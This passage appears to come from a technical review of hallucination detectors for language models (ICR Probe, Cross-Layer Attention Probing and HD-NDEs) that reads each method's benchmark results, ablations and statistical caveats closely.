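Both classifiers are tiny next to a language model with billions of parameters, so their difference in size hardly affects the total compute. The small number of inputs matters more, because it gives the classifier fewer chances to learn accidental patterns. But ICR Probe needs the attention scores from every head and the hidden states of all context tokens at every layer. Fast implementations of attention usually avoid storing those scores, so obtaining them may slow the model down.

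The network's design also ignores the order of the layers. It can combine scores from different layers, but it could learn exactly as well if someone shuffled the layers in the same way for every answer.

### Results on three models and four data sets

Zhang and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. The questions came from HaluEval (a benchmark built for studying hallucinations), SQuAD (reading comprehension), HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TriviaQA. They sampled 10,000 examples from each data set and used 80% for training and 20% for testing. Each cell below gives the AUROC of ICR Probe first and that of SAPLMA second:

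| Model | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 | 0.844 / 0.810 | 0.814 / 0.718 | 0.841 / 0.819 | 0.800 / 0.775 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.800 / 0.780 | 0.746 / 0.693 | 0.792 / 0.775 | 0.768 / 0.823 |
| Llama-3 | 0.760 / 0.724 | 0.763 / 0.711 | 0.798 / 0.770 | 0.733 / 0.765 |

ICR Probe did better in 10 of the 12 combinations and worse on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5 and Llama-3. Its average lead over all 12 was about 0.025. With 2,000 test answers split evenly between right and wrong, one AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.01. A lead of 0.02 in a single combination is therefore modest evidence, but chance is unlikely to explain the consistency across combinations.

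SQuAD accounts for about two-thirds of the total lead. On the other three data sets, the average lead is only 0.011. The lead also varies by model, from 0.009 for Qwen2.5 to 0.044 for Gemma-2. Zhang and colleagues used Gemma-2 to compare different numbers of tokens and classifier depths, and the scores for the settings they chose match the main results for that model. They may therefore have chosen these settings using the test answers, which would slightly favour ICR Probe on Gemma-2.

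Tests on the 3-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 make it less likely that the lead depends on this tuning. ICR Probe beat SAPLMA on all four data sets with both models, by an average of 0.038 with the smaller model and 0.039 with the larger. On TriviaQA, SAPLMA scored 0.75 with the 3-billion model, 0.82 with the 7-billion model and 0.78 with the 14-billion model, while ICR Probe stayed between 0.76 and 0.78. ICR Probe therefore lost to SAPLMA on TriviaQA with the 7-billion model mainly because SAPLMA scored unusually high.

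That variation could reflect which layer SAPLMA used. Zhang and colleagues say it uses "specific layers" but do not name them or report searching for the best one. Their results show that ICR Probe can beat one version of a single-layer probe, which is easier than beating a probe trained on the best layer.

With uniform attention, ICR Probe averaged 0.783 on Gemma-2, almost the same as SAPLMA's 0.780, and beat SAPLMA only on SQuAD. So much of the signal remains without attention, but ICR Probe's lead over SAPLMA on the other three data sets depends on it.

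ICR Probe also beat semantic entropy in all 12 combinations, although it needs only one answer and semantic entropy is computed from several sampled answers. The margin was about 0.01 on TriviaQA and up to 0.09 elsewhere. HaluEval comes with supplied answers, but the models almost certainly wrote their own, because semantic entropy scored between 0.75 and 0.79 on it and sampling methods perform close to chance on supplied answers. Zhang and colleagues say that the labels came from annotated hallucination data sets, but they give no rule for deciding whether a newly generated answer was right.

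### Much lower scores in OpenHalDet

The lead over SAPLMA disappeared when another group ran both methods. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 detectors on the same generated answers from four newer models, two Llama and two Qwen3. GPT-4o mini labelled each answer by comparing it with reference answers, and the researchers excluded cases where the model declined to answer.

Li and colleagues averaged each detector's scores over eight question-answering data sets, including HaluEval, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a later version of SQuAD. ICR Probe averaged between 0.58 and 0.61, depending on the model, while SAPLMA averaged between 0.74 and 0.81. The study also covered seven other kinds of task, such as summarisation, mathematics and code. ICR Probe beat SAPLMA in two of the 32 combinations of model and kind of task.

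However, Li and colleagues used the ICR scores with a different classifier. When Zhang and colleagues varied the depth of their own classifier on Gemma-2 and TriviaQA, AUROC rose from 0.64 with the shallowest network to 0.80 with the one they chose, a surprisingly large effect for a network with only 42 inputs. A less suitable classifier could by itself bring the score close to the range that Li and colleagues found.

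The *OpenHalDet* result suggests that ICR scores are harder to use than the original results imply, although it does not exactly replicate the original detector. Lee and colleagues also found a low AUROC, 0.578, but they used supplied answers and tested the detector outside its intended setting. Running the original classifier on the *OpenHalDet* answers would help show whether the poor performance comes from a weak signal or a poor choice of classifier.

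### How much the extra layers add

Before training any classifier, Zhang and colleagues ranked the HaluEval answers by the ICR score from one layer at a time. The best layer, layer 11 of Qwen2.5, reached an AUROC of 0.769, and ten layers exceeded 0.7. With a single number per answer, layer 11 scored only 0.011 below SAPLMA, which used thousands of inputs to reach 0.780. The full ICR Probe, a classifier trained on the scores from all layers, reached 0.800, an improvement of 0.031 over layer 11 alone.

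The corresponding best single-layer scores were 0.745 for Llama-3, at layer 10, and 0.731 for Gemma-2, at layer 21. If these also come from HaluEval, which seems likely, the full detector added 0.015 on Llama-3 and 0.112 on Gemma-2. Llama-3's single-layer score would then also beat SAPLMA's 0.724, another reason to suspect that this version of SAPLMA was not the best possible single-layer probe.

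Zhang and colleagues also removed about a third of Gemma-2's layers at a time:

| Layers removed | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.844 | 0.814 | 0.841 | 0.800 |
| Early (0–13) | 0.783 | 0.805 | 0.813 | 0.789 |
| Middle (15–28) | 0.777 | 0.758 | 0.742 | 0.720 |
| Deep (29–41) | 0.729 | 0.792 | 0.794 | 0.766 |

Removing the middle layers lowered performance the most on three of the four data sets, and by an average of 0.075 across all four. On HaluEval, removing the deep layers lowered it more, by 0.115. Removing the early layers lowered it by 0.01 or less on SQuAD and little more on TriviaQA, but by 0.06 on HaluEval. Removing any group of layers lowered performance on every data set.

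A probe on hidden states may not need all these layers. Each ICR score describes only the update made at its own layer, so leaving out a layer removes that information from the detector's input. A hidden state is a running sum, so it may still contain much of what earlier layers added. To test whether ICR scores add anything, researchers could train one classifier on a good layer's hidden state and another on that hidden state plus the ICR scores, then compare the two.

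Zhang and colleagues argue that the pattern of updates is a property of the model rather than of a particular data set. They also report that ICR Probe loses less accuracy than SAPLMA on data sets absent from training. The similarity of the average patterns across data sets only partly supports their argument, because a detector depends on how right and wrong answers deviate from the average, and those deviations could still differ between data sets.

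### Common tokens and averaging

Zhang and colleagues applied the detector to individual tokens in three short answers to see which parts it responds to. The output here is the estimated probability that the token is not hallucinated, so a low value indicates a likely hallucination.

In one example, the model was asked for the minimum area of a business district in the Philippines and answered "18.5 hectares", while the reference answer was 100 hectares. The detector gave the digit "8" a probability of 0.99 and the token "hectares" a probability of 0.04. Zhang and colleagues count the low value as a success, although the error was in the number rather than the unit. The low value for "hectares" may still reflect the whole phrase, since the hidden states at that token can include information about the preceding number.

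In another case, the model was asked for the official name of a military draft and answered "The Vietnam War draft", while the reference answer was "Conscription in the United States". "Vietnam", "War" and "draft" received values between 0.17 and 0.28, but "The" received 0.98 and the full stop 0.99. In the third case, the model correctly answered "The Cree" to a question about a Canadian First Nations group. "Cree" received only 0.55, barely on the correct side of 0.5, and a blank token after the full stop received 0.06.

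The detector therefore failed on common words, punctuation and spaces, in both directions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it mainly responds to the key tokens in an answer and that the others act as noise. Three examples are too few to establish this, and the test is somewhat unfair because the detector was trained on averages over whole answers, not on single tokens.

But if they are right, averaging over all tokens is a weakness. In the draft answer, only three of the seven tokens listed are informative. The mean of the seven probabilities is 0.52, compared with 0.58 for the five tokens of the correct Cree answer, so averaging almost hides the clear warnings. ICR Probe averages the scores before classifying them, not the final probabilities, so its results for the full answers could differ more than these means do. Averaging still gives a full stop the same weight as the name that makes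 an answer right or wrong, and the problem would probably be worse in longer answers with only one or two key facts.

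## Cross-Layer Attention Probing: a small transformer that reads all layers

ICR Probe reduces each layer to one number and averages over all the tokens in an answer. Cross-Layer Attention Probing (CLAP) instead uses the full hidden state from every layer, but only at the answer's last token. Suresh and colleagues pass this sequence of states to a small transformer, the same kind of network as the language model. The transformer learns which layers to use, and these can differ from one answer to the next.

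### From hidden states to a score

CLAP treats layers much as a language model treats words, with each layer's hidden state as one item in a sequence. For Llama-7B, the sequence has 32 items of 4,096 numbers each. A learned matrix P first shrinks every item to 128 numbers:

z_l = P · x_l

The whole sequence then contains about as many numbers as one original hidden state. Judging by the published parameter counts, all layers share the same matrix. Suresh and colleagues argue that the running sum in the residual stream keeps the layers in a common space. Representational drift could weaken that argument, but the compression seems to do little harm. For Llama-7B on TriviaQA, validation AUROC stayed between 0.838 and 0.844 for item sizes from 128 to 4,096 numbers.

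CLAP then puts a *summary token* at the front of the sequence, a learned vector that starts out the same for every answer and collects information from the language model's layers. The sequence passes through one or two transformer encoder layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. A linear classifier turns the summary token's final state into a score for the answer.

Suresh and colleagues write that CLAP has 15,000 parameters for a 2-billion-parameter model, but one of their tables lists 930,000 for Gemma-2B. For Llama-7B, the version with two encoder layers has 1.1 million parameters and needs about 40 million arithmetic operations per answer, compared with about 4,000 for a linear probe on one layer. Llama-7B uses roughly 14 billion operations to generate a single token, so either detector adds very little computation.

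Reading only the last token could be a weakness. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that hidden states there often contain noise from repetition or off-topic text, and recommends the last token of the first sentence instead. However, in *Towards Improving Open-box Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2024) got better results from the last token than from the first generated token, the least probable token or the maximum over all tokens. They tested Llama-7B and Alpaca-7B, a version of Llama trained to follow instructions.

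### What attention over layers can express

The simplest way to use all layers is to join the shortened hidden states end to end and train a linear classifier on the result:

score = w_1 · z_1 + w_2 · z_2 + … + w_L · z_L + b

Here each layer has its own weights w_l, which are the same for every answer. Max-pooling discards more information because it keeps only the largest value of each coordinate across the layers, and the classifier can't tell which layer that value came from.

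In CLAP, the summary token receives a weighted sum of vectors computed from the layers:

u = α_1 v_1 + α_2 v_2 + … + α_L v_L

Each v_l is a learned transformation of z_l. The weight α_l comes from a softmax over relevance scores, which depend on the hidden states. The formula omits the summary token's weight on itself. If three layers have relevance scores of 0, 2 and 0 for one answer, their weights are about 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, so u comes mostly from layer 2. For another answer, the scores might be 0, 0 and 2, and u would come mostly from layer 3.

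CLAP can also detect combinations of values across layers that a linear classifier misses. For example, if the only signal is whether a coordinate has the same sign at two layers, a linear classifier on the concatenated layers has an AUROC of 0.5, but a transformer can learn to check whether the signs match. An ordinary neural network given the concatenated layers could also learn this, but *Cross-Layer Attention Probing* does not compare CLAP with one.

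Suresh and colleagues hypothesize that the useful layers differ from task to task. This does not require the flexibility of attention, because they train a separate detector for each data set, and a linear classifier on the joined layers could already learn different weights for each one. Attention adds something only if the useful layers vary between answers within a data set, or if the signal lies in a combination of layers.

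CLAP may also have trouble telling which layer each hidden state came from. Attention ignores the order of its inputs unless their positions are marked, and Suresh and colleagues arrange the layers in order but don't describe marking their positions. Without position markers, shuffling the layers would leave the score unchanged. Hidden states from different layers probably differ enough for the network to tell them apart, but it has to learn to do so. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) describes a related detector that covers every layer and every token and explicitly encodes layer and token positions.

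### Five models and three kinds of questions

Suresh and colleagues tested Cross-Layer Attention Probing on answers that Llama-7B, Alpaca-7B, Vicuna-7B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated from memory. TriviaQA and Natural Questions (questions that people typed into Google) each provided 5,000 prompts for training and 1,800 for testing. StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps of reasoning, provided 1,832 for training and 458 for testing. In the main test, the models used *greedy* decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. The results are averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

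For the first two data sets, an answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, was at least 0.3. Earlier work had found that this rule agreed with human labels 96% of the time. But the usual version of ROUGE-1 penalises extra words. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" scores 0.29 and would count as a hallucination.

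This may have especially affected Vicuna, since chat models often answer in full sentences. The rule marked 85% of its greedy TriviaQA answers as hallucinated, compared with 43% for its base model, Llama-7B. Vicuna also had the highest AUROC on TriviaQA, 0.94 for a linear probe on the last layer. Some of that score could come from the probe recognising wordy answers.

On StrategyQA, the label depended only on the final yes or no, so an answer reached by guessing or faulty reasoning could still count as correct. Refusals counted as hallucinations on every data set, but they were rare on the other two. Suresh and colleagues left out Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions because the rule marked more than 95% of its greedy answers as hallucinated.

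### Small gains over the last layer

The table shows average AUROC on greedy answers for detectors trained on greedy answers:

| Model | Linear probe, last layer | Neural network, last layer | CLAP | Best attention head | Word probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.777 | 0.772 | 0.781 | 0.640 | 0.690 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.852 | 0.858 | 0.866 | 0.812 | 0.786 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.884 | 0.882 | 0.885 | 0.780 | 0.804 |
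| Gemma-2B | 0.702 | 0.712 | 0.727 | 0.735 | 0.628 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.681 | 0.666 | 0.697 |

CLAP beat the linear probe on every model, by between 0.001 and 0.025. The average lead was 0.013, or 0.010 over the neural network.

The results on individual data sets are more mixed. CLAP beat the linear probe in 10 of the 14 combinations of model and data set, tied in one and lost in three. Its lead on Alpaca came almost entirely from StrategyQA, where it scored 0.842 against the linear probe's 0.801. With only 458 test answers, each of those scores has a standard error of about 0.02. The three training runs don't remove this uncertainty, because they vary the random seed and not the test questions.

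The gains on Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B are more convincing because the test sets are four times larger. CLAP was ahead by about 0.03 on TriviaQA for both models, and by 0.034 on Natural Questions for Gemma-2B.

Even so, a simpler detector had a higher average on each of these two models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the detector based on word probabilities led only because of StrategyQA, where it scored 0.56 and CLAP was at chance. On TriviaQA, CLAP scored 0.863 and the simpler detector 0.833. On Gemma-2B, the best alternative to CLAP was a linear probe on the output of one attention head, which Suresh and colleagues chose using validation data. This probe beat CLAP on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

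### Would a better layer have been enough?

The two main baselines use only the last layer, which is often not the best one. On Gemma-2B, where CLAP had its largest lead over them, a linear probe on a single well-chosen attention head did better than CLAP. But single heads did badly on Llama-7B, so they are not a reliable substitute for a probe on a whole layer.

In their 2024 study, Suresh and colleagues included a best-layer probe. They trained a linear probe on every layer of Llama-7B and Alpaca-7B, picked the most accurate one on validation data, and tested it on the same three data sets. Across the six combinations of model and data set, its AUROC was on average 0.014 higher than the last-layer probe's, while CLAP's was 0.009 higher.

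The comparison is inexact because the 2024 probes had only 2,000 training prompts for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, while CLAP had 5,000. For StrategyQA, both studies used the same number of training and test questions:

| StrategyQA | Last layer, 2024 | Best layer, 2024 | Last layer, 2025 | CLAP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.622 | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.657 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.821 | 0.835 | 0.801 | 0.842 |

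The best-layer probe scored higher than CLAP on Llama-7B and lower on Alpaca, by less than 0.01 each time. The last-layer probe's score changed by 0.02 to 0.03 between the two studies, although the method was nominally the same. That change is larger than most of CLAP's leads, so these results don't show which detector is better. They suggest that choosing a good layer could account for much of CLAP's advantage. Lee and colleagues later ran CLAP's official code on supplied answers and found that it beat a last-layer probe but lost to a middle-layer one.

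A similar idea has worked better in image models. Ciernik and colleagues (2026) used attention to combine all the layers of vision transformers and reported consistent, substantial gains over standard linear probes across 20 data sets. Intermediate layers helped most on tasks unlike the models' original training data. This supports using intermediate layers, but it is again unclear how much a well-chosen single layer would gain.

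### Training on several answers to the same question

A model that answers a question wrongly may get it right on another attempt. Suresh and colleagues wanted their detectors to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which is called *fine-grained* detection. In addition to the greedy answer, they sampled 10 answers to each TriviaQA and Natural Questions prompt and 8 to each StrategyQA prompt, choosing tokens at random according to the model's probabilities. They labelled every answer separately and trained the detectors on the greedy and sampled answers together.

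On greedy test answers, the extra training data changed CLAP's average AUROC by between −0.003 and +0.009. The effect was much larger on sampled test answers:

| Model | Linear probe, greedy training | Linear probe, with samples | CLAP, greedy training | CLAP, with samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.758 | 0.888 | 0.743 | 0.899 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.848 | 0.860 | 0.848 | 0.881 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.908 | 0.931 | 0.911 | 0.933 |
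| Gemma-2B | 0.654 | 0.734 | 0.697 | 0.765 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.683 | 0.735 | 0.696 | 0.749 |

The new data raised CLAP's AUROC by an average of 0.066 and the linear probe's by 0.059. With samples in the training data, CLAP led the linear probe by an average of 0.016. Most of the improvement therefore came from the data, and a single-layer probe could achieve it too.

AUROC is also a poor measure of fine-grained detection if it pools the answers to all questions, as it appears to do here. For example, an easy question might have nine right answers and one wrong, and a hard one might have one right and nine wrong. A detector that gives every answer to the hard question the same high score, and every answer to the easy one the same low score, cannot distinguish between answers to the same question. Yet its AUROC over all 20 answers is 0.90. Calculating AUROC within each question and then averaging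 would test the claim more directly.

How the training examples were grouped mattered more than the choice of detector. Neural networks train on small batches of examples, and Suresh and colleagues kept all the answers to a question in the same batch. When they assigned answers to batches at random, CLAP's AUROC on sampled answers fell from 0.933 to 0.804 for Vicuna and by around 0.1 for Llama-7B and Alpaca. The linear probe lost about as much. Random assignment made almost no difference for Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

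The size of this effect is hard to explain, because the training objective scores each answer separately and never compares answers within a batch. With random batches, CLAP did worse on Vicuna's sampled answers than when it trained on greedy answers alone, even though it had many more examples. The training may have been unstable, in which case differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between detectors could partly reflect how well each one happened to train.

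### Joining the layers without attention

To test whether attention helps, Suresh and colleagues replaced it with max-pooling or with simple concatenation, which joins the layers end to end. They ran this ablation only on Llama-7B. The table adds the last-layer probe from their main experiment:

| Detector | Parameters | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 4,000 | 0.820 | 0.859 |
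| Max-pooling over layers | 4,000 | 0.774 | 0.829 |
| Projection to 128 numbers, then concatenation | 528,000 | 0.827 | 0.870 |
| CLAP, one encoder layer | 862,000 | 0.818 | 0.858 |
| CLAP, two encoder layers | 1.1 million | 0.820 | 0.866 |

Concatenation did better than CLAP on both data sets with about half as many parameters. Wider projections scored about the same, and keeping the full hidden states raised the scores slightly, to 0.831 and 0.871. The differences are small, but they are no evidence that attention helps on familiar data. Max-pooling did worse than the last layer alone, so reading more layers can lower the score if the detector combines them badly.

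Concatenation beat the last-layer probe by 0.007 and 0.011, which suggests that the other layers contain some useful information. The experiment did not include a best-layer probe, so it is unclear whether that information is spread over many layers or available from one good layer. Llama-7B is also a poor model for testing attention, because CLAP had almost no lead with that model. Repeating the ablation on Gemma-2B or Llama-3.1-8B would be more informative.

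Suresh and colleagues also compared CLAP with a token-trajectory detector, which uses attention to combine the last 20 tokens at a single point in the network, chosen with validation data. On TriviaQA with Gemma-2B and 2,000 training examples, this detector had an AUROC of 0.777 with about 2,000 parameters, compared with 0.763 for CLAP with 930,000. The difference in AUROC is about the size of the variation between training runs, but reading more tokens seems at least as useful here as reading more layers. Their argument for attention relies mainly on transfer, where they report an advantage for CLAP over both alternatives.

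### Regenerating flagged answers or abstaining

A detector can do more than warn the user. Suresh and colleagues used CLAP, trained with sampled answers, in the following procedure:

1. The language model writes a greedy answer.
2. CLAP scores it, and the system returns the answer if the score is below a cut-off chosen on validation data.
3. Otherwise, the model writes a second answer by another method.
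4. CLAP scores the second answer, and the system returns it if it passes.
5. If CLAP flags both answers, the system abstains.

The second answer came mainly from DoLa, a method that compares the next-word probabilities at the last layer with those at an earlier layer and favours words whose probability has risen. DoLa can fix errors, but it also makes some correct answers wrong. On TriviaQA with Llama-7B, using it for every question lowered the share of correct answers from 57.3% to 48.6%.

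They tested the procedure on TriviaQA and StrategyQA with the three 7-billion-parameter models. On average, 42.1% of the default answers were not hallucinated. With the full procedure, the system abstained on 27.0% of questions, and 65.7% of the answers it did give were not hallucinated. These two percentages have different denominators, so the table converts the results to shares of all questions:

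| Strategy | Correct | Hallucinated | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the greedy answer | 42.1% | 57.9% | 0% |
| Always use DoLa | 49.1% | 50.9% | 0% |
| Abstain if CLAP flags the greedy answer | 33.4% | 15.1% | 51.5% |
| Use DoLa if CLAP flags the greedy answer | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Full procedure | 48.3% | 24.7% | 27.0% |

The full procedure gave about as many correct answers as using DoLa every time, with half as many hallucinations. Abstaining straight away left even fewer hallucinations but withheld many more correct answers. The better choice depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Even with the full procedure, about a third of the answers users received were wrong.

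The benefit also depends on the quality of the second answer. When Suresh and colleagues replaced DoLa with one random sample, only 26.9% of the second answers were correct. Using them whenever CLAP flagged the greedy answer, without abstaining, gave 42.7% correct answers overall, barely more than the default. For Llama-7B, this made the results worse.

A linear probe on the last layer achieves most of the improvement. When Suresh and colleagues ran the same procedure with this probe, 67.8% of the answers given were correct for Llama-7B and 66.6% for Alpaca, compared with 69.5% and 66.7% with CLAP. The abstention rates were similar for Llama-7B, but for Alpaca the system abstained on 30.2% of questions with CLAP and 33.1% with the linear probe.

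## HD-NDEs: neural differential equations fitted to a sequence of hidden states

Suresh and colleagues compared CLAP with a detector that reads 20 tokens at one point in the network, and found that the extra tokens were at least as useful as the extra layers. *HD-NDEs* (Hallucination Detection-Neural Differential Equations; Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) takes the hidden state of every token at a single layer, usually the last, and fits a differential equation to the sequence. Because it reads only one layer, its results can't show whether reading more layers helps, although it is easy to mistake for a cross-layer detector.

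### Why it looks like a model of the layers

The update that each layer adds to the residual stream has the same form as one step of Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically, with depth as time. *A Neural ODE Interpretation of Transformer Layers* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses this similarity to redesign the layers, and *Neural ODE Transformers* describes a language model whose weights are functions of a continuous layer index. Li, Geng and colleagues cite similar work as part of their motivation. In their own equations, however, time is the token's position in the sequence, so x_0 is the hidden state of the first token and x_1 that of the second.

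A literature search up to December 2026 found no hallucination detector that fits a neural differential equation across the layers. A few detectors take a similar approach. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) feeds the changes from layer to layer into an LSTM, a recurrent network similar to a GRU. *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (2026) tracks each token's path through the model's layers, and *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models* (2026) uses ideas about stability from dynamical systems theory to constrain a probe's training.

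Another recent detector models how embeddings change from token to token. *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (2026) fits two rules for predicting the next token's embedding, one to correct texts and one to hallucinated texts. The detector classifies a new text as a hallucination if the second rule predicts its embeddings better.

### Ordinary differential equations and two Euler steps

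A differential equation gives the rate at which something changes, and solving it means working out the path from a known starting point. Suppose that a quantity z starts at 4 and always shrinks at a rate of half its current value, so dz/dt = −0.5z. *Euler's method* pretends that the rate stays constant during each step. With steps of length 1,

z_(t+1) = z_t + f(t, z_t)

where f is the rate. The first step gives 4 − 0.5 × 4 = 2, and the second gives 2 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. The exact value at t = 2 is 1.472. Euler's method undershoots because z shrinks more slowly as it gets smaller, and the method only notices this at the start of the next step. The fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, which Li, Geng and colleagues use for their ordinary equation, computes the rate four times per step and arrives at 1.473.

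In a *neural* ordinary differential equation (neural ODE), nobody writes down the rule for the rate. A neural network f learns it from data:

z(t) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s, z(s)) ds, with z(0) = h(y)

The integral adds up the small changes between time 0 and time t. The vector z belongs to the detector and is separate from the language model's hidden states y. Another network, h, computes the starting value of z from y. Training adjusts both networks until the paths for right and wrong answers are easy to tell apart.

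The equation takes no input after the initial state z(0), so two answers with the same z(0) follow the same path. The tokens can therefore influence the result only through h.

### Controlled equations, where tokens enter along the way

A neural *controlled* differential equation (neural CDE) removes this restriction. It first draws a smooth curve Y through the hidden states of successive tokens, and then lets the movement of that curve drive z:

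z(t) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s, z(s)) dY(s)

The only visible difference is that dY replaces ds. z changes only when Y does, by an amount that f determines from the current z. In *On Neural Differential Equations*, Kidger (2022) points out the parallel with recurrent networks such as the GRU.

The Euler step now multiplies the rate by the change in Y:

z_(t+1) = z_t + f(t, z_t) × (Y_(t+1) − Y_t)

Take two imaginary three-token answers whose hidden states are single numbers. They begin and end at 0 and differ only in the middle. Let z start at 1 and let f(t, z) = z + t:

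| | Y at the three tokens | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0, 0.5, 0 | 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 1.5 + 2.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25 |
| Answer B | 0, −0.5, 0 | 1 + 1 × (−0.5) = 0.5 | 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 |

A probe on the last token reads 0 in both cases, so it can't separate the answers. The controlled equation can, because z ends at 0.25 for one and 1.25 for the other. The plain average of the three numbers is much simpler and also separates them, since it is 0.17 for answer A and −0.17 for answer B.

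### Stochastic equations, which add noise

A neural *stochastic* differential equation (neural SDE) starts from the ordinary one and adds a random term:

z(t) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵗ f(s, z(s)) ds + ∫₀ᵗ g(s, z(s)) dW(s)

W is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, and the network g sets how strongly the noise shakes z at each moment. To solve the equation, Li, Geng and colleagues take ordinary Euler steps and add a random number, scaled by g, to each one. The same answer could therefore get slightly different scores on different runs unless the operator averages several runs or fixes the noise. Li, Geng and colleagues do not explain how they handled this at test time. Noise during training can make a network less likely to memorise its examples, which may matter here because the training sets are small.

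In the formula as printed, the stochastic equation shares the limitation of the ordinary one: the tokens affect it only through z(0).

### From hidden states to a score

The whole detector has four steps:

1. The language model reads the text, and the detector keeps the hidden state of every token at the chosen layer.
2. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) shortens each hidden state to 1,024 numbers. PCA finds the directions in which the data vary most and keeps the coordinates along those. The original length is 4,096 for Llama-2-7B and 5,120 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama.
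3. A solver computes the path of z, with one value for each token.
4. A learned function combines these values into one vector, and a linear classifier turns it into the probability of a hallucination.

The network f, which computes the rate of change, has 8 layers in the controlled equation and 10 in the other two, so it holds a large part of the detector's capacity. Li, Geng and colleagues chose these depths and 1,024 dimensions after comparing results for Vicuna-13B on two data sets that also appear in their main results. This may slightly favour their method in those two cases.

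To train the networks, they use the *adjoint method*. Let a(t) measure how much the training loss would change if z(t) moved slightly. This quantity follows a differential equation of its own,

da/dt = −a · ∂f/∂z

which the solver runs backwards from the end of the text to the beginning. The method saves memory because the computer doesn't need to store every intermediate step. Training takes about twice as long as for SAPLMA.

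It is unclear whether h takes the state of one token, as in its description, or the whole sequence, as in the formula. If h took only the first token's state, the ordinary differential equation could not distinguish "The earth orbits the sun" from "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", since both begin with the same word. The results below are well above chance on pairs like this one, so h presumably takes more than the first token.

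### Statements that differ by a word or two

The first experiment uses a harder version of Azaria and Mitchell's true-false sentences. Li, Geng and colleagues asked GPT-4o to reverse the truth of a statement while changing as few words as possible. They selected 500 to 560 statements on each of four topics (companies, scientific facts, cities and inventions) and tested six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Alpaca, Vicuna, Mistral and Gemma families.

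They compared HD-NDEs with three classifiers that each read a single token: SAPLMA, which reads the last token; MIND, which labels its training data automatically; and Probe@Exact, which looks for the token that contains the answer. All of them used the last layer. The second column below gives each detector's average AUROC over the 24 combinations of model and topic. The third gives the average over another 24 combinations, from the question-answering experiment described later.

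| Detector | Edited statements | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.618 | 0.870 |
| MIND | 0.633 | 0.877 |
| Probe@Exact | 0.630 | 0.882 |
| Neural ODE | 0.703 | 0.877 |
| Neural CDE | 0.759 | 0.896 |
| Neural SDE | 0.760 | 0.892 |

On the edited statements, the controlled and stochastic equations beat SAPLMA by 0.14 on average, a far larger lead than ICR Probe or CLAP had over their single-layer baselines. They beat MIND, the strongest of the three baselines, by nearly 0.13. The ordinary equation gains about half as much. Across combinations of equation, topic and model, the lead over SAPLMA ranges from almost nothing (the ordinary equation on scientific facts with Llama-2-7B) to 0.24 (the controlled one on inventions with Gemma-2-9B). Li, Geng and colleagues also report that the equations kept their lead on inventions after training only on the other three topics.

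Individual scores in these results are noisy. SAPLMA was trained on about three-quarters of each data set and tested on the rest. If the other detectors used the same split, each test set held only 125 to 140 statements, and an AUROC near 0.76 has a standard error of about 0.04. This could explain why, with Llama-2-13B, the stochastic equation scored 0.09 higher than the controlled one on cities but 0.09 lower on inventions. Noise of this size can't explain an average lead of 0.14.

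The baselines did surprisingly badly, though. SAPLMA scored between 0.54 and 0.60 on Llama-2-7B, where the original last-layer version had reached 71% accuracy. Some of the drop must come from the smaller edits, and some from training on roughly 400 statements instead of about 5,000.

The random split may also have lowered test performance. If a true statement went into the training set and its edited version into the test set, the training example nearest to the edited version would have the opposite label. A classifier that had memorised the training statements would then tend to misclassify the edited version. Li, Geng and colleagues do not mention keeping such pairs in the same set. The problem would affect every detector in the comparison, but not necessarily equally.

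### Question answering, where the lead almost disappears

The second experiment uses questions from TruthfulQA (which targets common misconceptions), TriviaQA, HaluEval and Natural Questions. The controlled equation scores 0.027 higher on average than SAPLMA and 0.015 higher than Probe@Exact, while the ordinary equation scores slightly lower than Probe@Exact.

Li, Geng and colleagues say the difference between their equations and the single-token methods is less than 6 points, or 0.06. The difference was larger for SAPLMA on HaluEval with Alpaca-13B, where it scored 0.895 and the stochastic equation scored 0.971, a gap of 0.076. The claim does hold when comparing the best equation with the best single-token method for each combination of model and dataset. The best equation scored higher in all 24 combinations, by at most 0.045.

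Both experiments test detectors on supplied answers. Where a question had several answers available, Li, Geng and colleagues chose the right and wrong answers whose spelling differed most. This tends to pair a short answer with a long one, so if the wrong answer is usually the longer one, a detector could identify it by length alone. TriviaQA and Natural Questions include only right answers, and Li, Geng and colleagues don't explain where the wrong ones came from.

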